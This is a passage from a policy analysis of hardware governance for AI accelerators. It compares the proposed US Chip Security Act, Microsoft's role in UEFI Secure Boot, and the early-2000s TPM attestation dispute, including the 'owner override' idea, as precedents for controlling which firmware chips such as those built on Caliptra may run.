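As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had just agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one, and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expected him to sign because he wants the military spending in it. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the March deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department would have until December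 2027 to impose the requirement.

| | Chip Security Act | Governance admission policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether a chip has gone to a forbidden place | Which firmware or workload a chip may run |
| Chips covered | Those outside the US | Any that the governing party can reach |
| Ways to comply | Inspections, company statements or location signals | A check that can refuse unapproved items |
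| After a failed check | The chip maker notifies the government | The firmware or workload doesn't run |

The Act is therefore a good precedent for binding vendors by law without a standards body's consent. If the Commerce Department required a firmware mechanism, each vendor could write its own, and the TAC's voting rule wouldn't matter. But the Act is a poor precedent for controlling what chips run, because a company that tracked every exported GPU would still have no duty to check a customer's firmware or training runs.

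Companies can also lobby against such laws. In 2025, NVIDIA led a campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips bound for China. NVIDIA has since signalled that it is open to some export limits, but a limit on what its American customers may compute would threaten a much larger part of its business.

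### Microsoft's role in UEFI Secure Boot

Microsoft neither made nor owns most PCs, but it already helps decide which software may start them. UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts a PC, and its Secure Boot feature checks the signature on the operating system's boot program. The firmware holds a list of trusted keys and a list of revoked keys and programs. PC makers normally put Microsoft's keys on the trusted list and also install a key that lets Microsoft update both lists.

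A company that distributes another operating system, such as Linux, can pass this check by having Microsoft sign a small boot program called *shim*, which contains the distributor's own key. Microsoft reviews shim before signing it. At power-on, the PC accepts shim because of Microsoft's signature, and shim then uses the distributor's key to check the rest of the boot software.

Microsoft got this role through its Windows 8 logo, not from the UEFI standard. In 2012, it required new PCs with the logo to have Secure Boot with Microsoft's keys, and PC makers wanted the logo. A regulator could use permission to sell accelerators in the same way. This would be harder with Caliptra, because its ROM recognises only two signers, while UEFI's lists have room for many.

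Secure Boot's history also shows that approval is hard to withdraw. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the boot program that most Linux systems use. Blocking the affected programs took 150 hashes and three certificates, which used about a third of the space PCs typically have for revocations. Developers then added version numbers to shim so that one entry could exclude every older version, much as Caliptra's SVN does. BlackLotus, malware that researchers described in 2023, used a genuine old Windows boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but hadn't revoked the old program, because doing so could have stopped existing PCs and recovery disks from starting.

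The biggest difference is that a governing party couldn't offer owners an off switch, because the owners it wanted to restrict would use it. Microsoft required makers of ordinary Windows 8 PCs to let the owner switch Secure Boot off and install other keys. An owner who disliked Microsoft's role could end it in a few minutes, which probably did a lot to limit opposition. Microsoft forbade this on Windows tablets with Arm processors, and from Windows 10 on it let PC makers decide whether to include an off switch.

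### The dispute over Trusted Platform Modules

The fight over the TPM was about attestation. In the early 2000s, critics such as the security researcher Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman warned that attestation would let outsiders control people's computers. A film company, for instance, could refuse to send a film to any PC that didn't attest to running approved playback software, so the owner would have to give up control of the PC to watch the film.

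In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise he called *owner override*, which would let the owner instruct the TPM to report any measurements the owner chose. Outsiders could then no longer use attestation against the owner. A company could still use it to detect an intruder in its own machines, because the intruder couldn't give that instruction.

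Owner override on accelerators would let an owner run the modified power-management firmware $P'$ while the chip reported $H(P)$. An operator could still use attestation to check its own chips in every way that Caliptra's designers describe, but attestation would be useless to a governing party. The Trusted Computing Group didn't adopt the proposal, and Caliptra has no such feature. Cloud companies now have a commercial reason to leave owner override out, because tenants in confidential computing need reports that the cloud operator can't falsify.

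Manufacturers shipped TPMs for years while most owners ignored them. Microsoft then gave owners a use for the chips with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows Vista, but it didn't require a TPM until Windows 11 in 2021. The film companies' version of attestation never became normal on PCs, though online games came closer to it. Since 2021, Riot Games has required a TPM and Secure Boot for playing Valorant on Windows 11, to make cheating harder. Riot treats the PC's owner as the possible attacker, as a regulator would, and it can enforce the requirement because it controls access to its servers.

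Governments also objected to the TPM. In 2013, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators would lose some control over their computers if they used Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0. China developed its own equivalent, with Chinese algorithms. Both reactions resemble the questions about the H20. Governments would probably react the same way to a governance policy under American control, and they would have more reason to.

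The TPM's critics mostly spoke for individual PC owners, who had little influence over the companies that wrote the standard. Accelerators have far fewer buyers, and some of the largest, including Google and Microsoft, helped write Caliptra. The loss of control would affect those two companies directly, and if the TAC's four members have equal votes, Google and Microsoft could together block a change to Caliptra.
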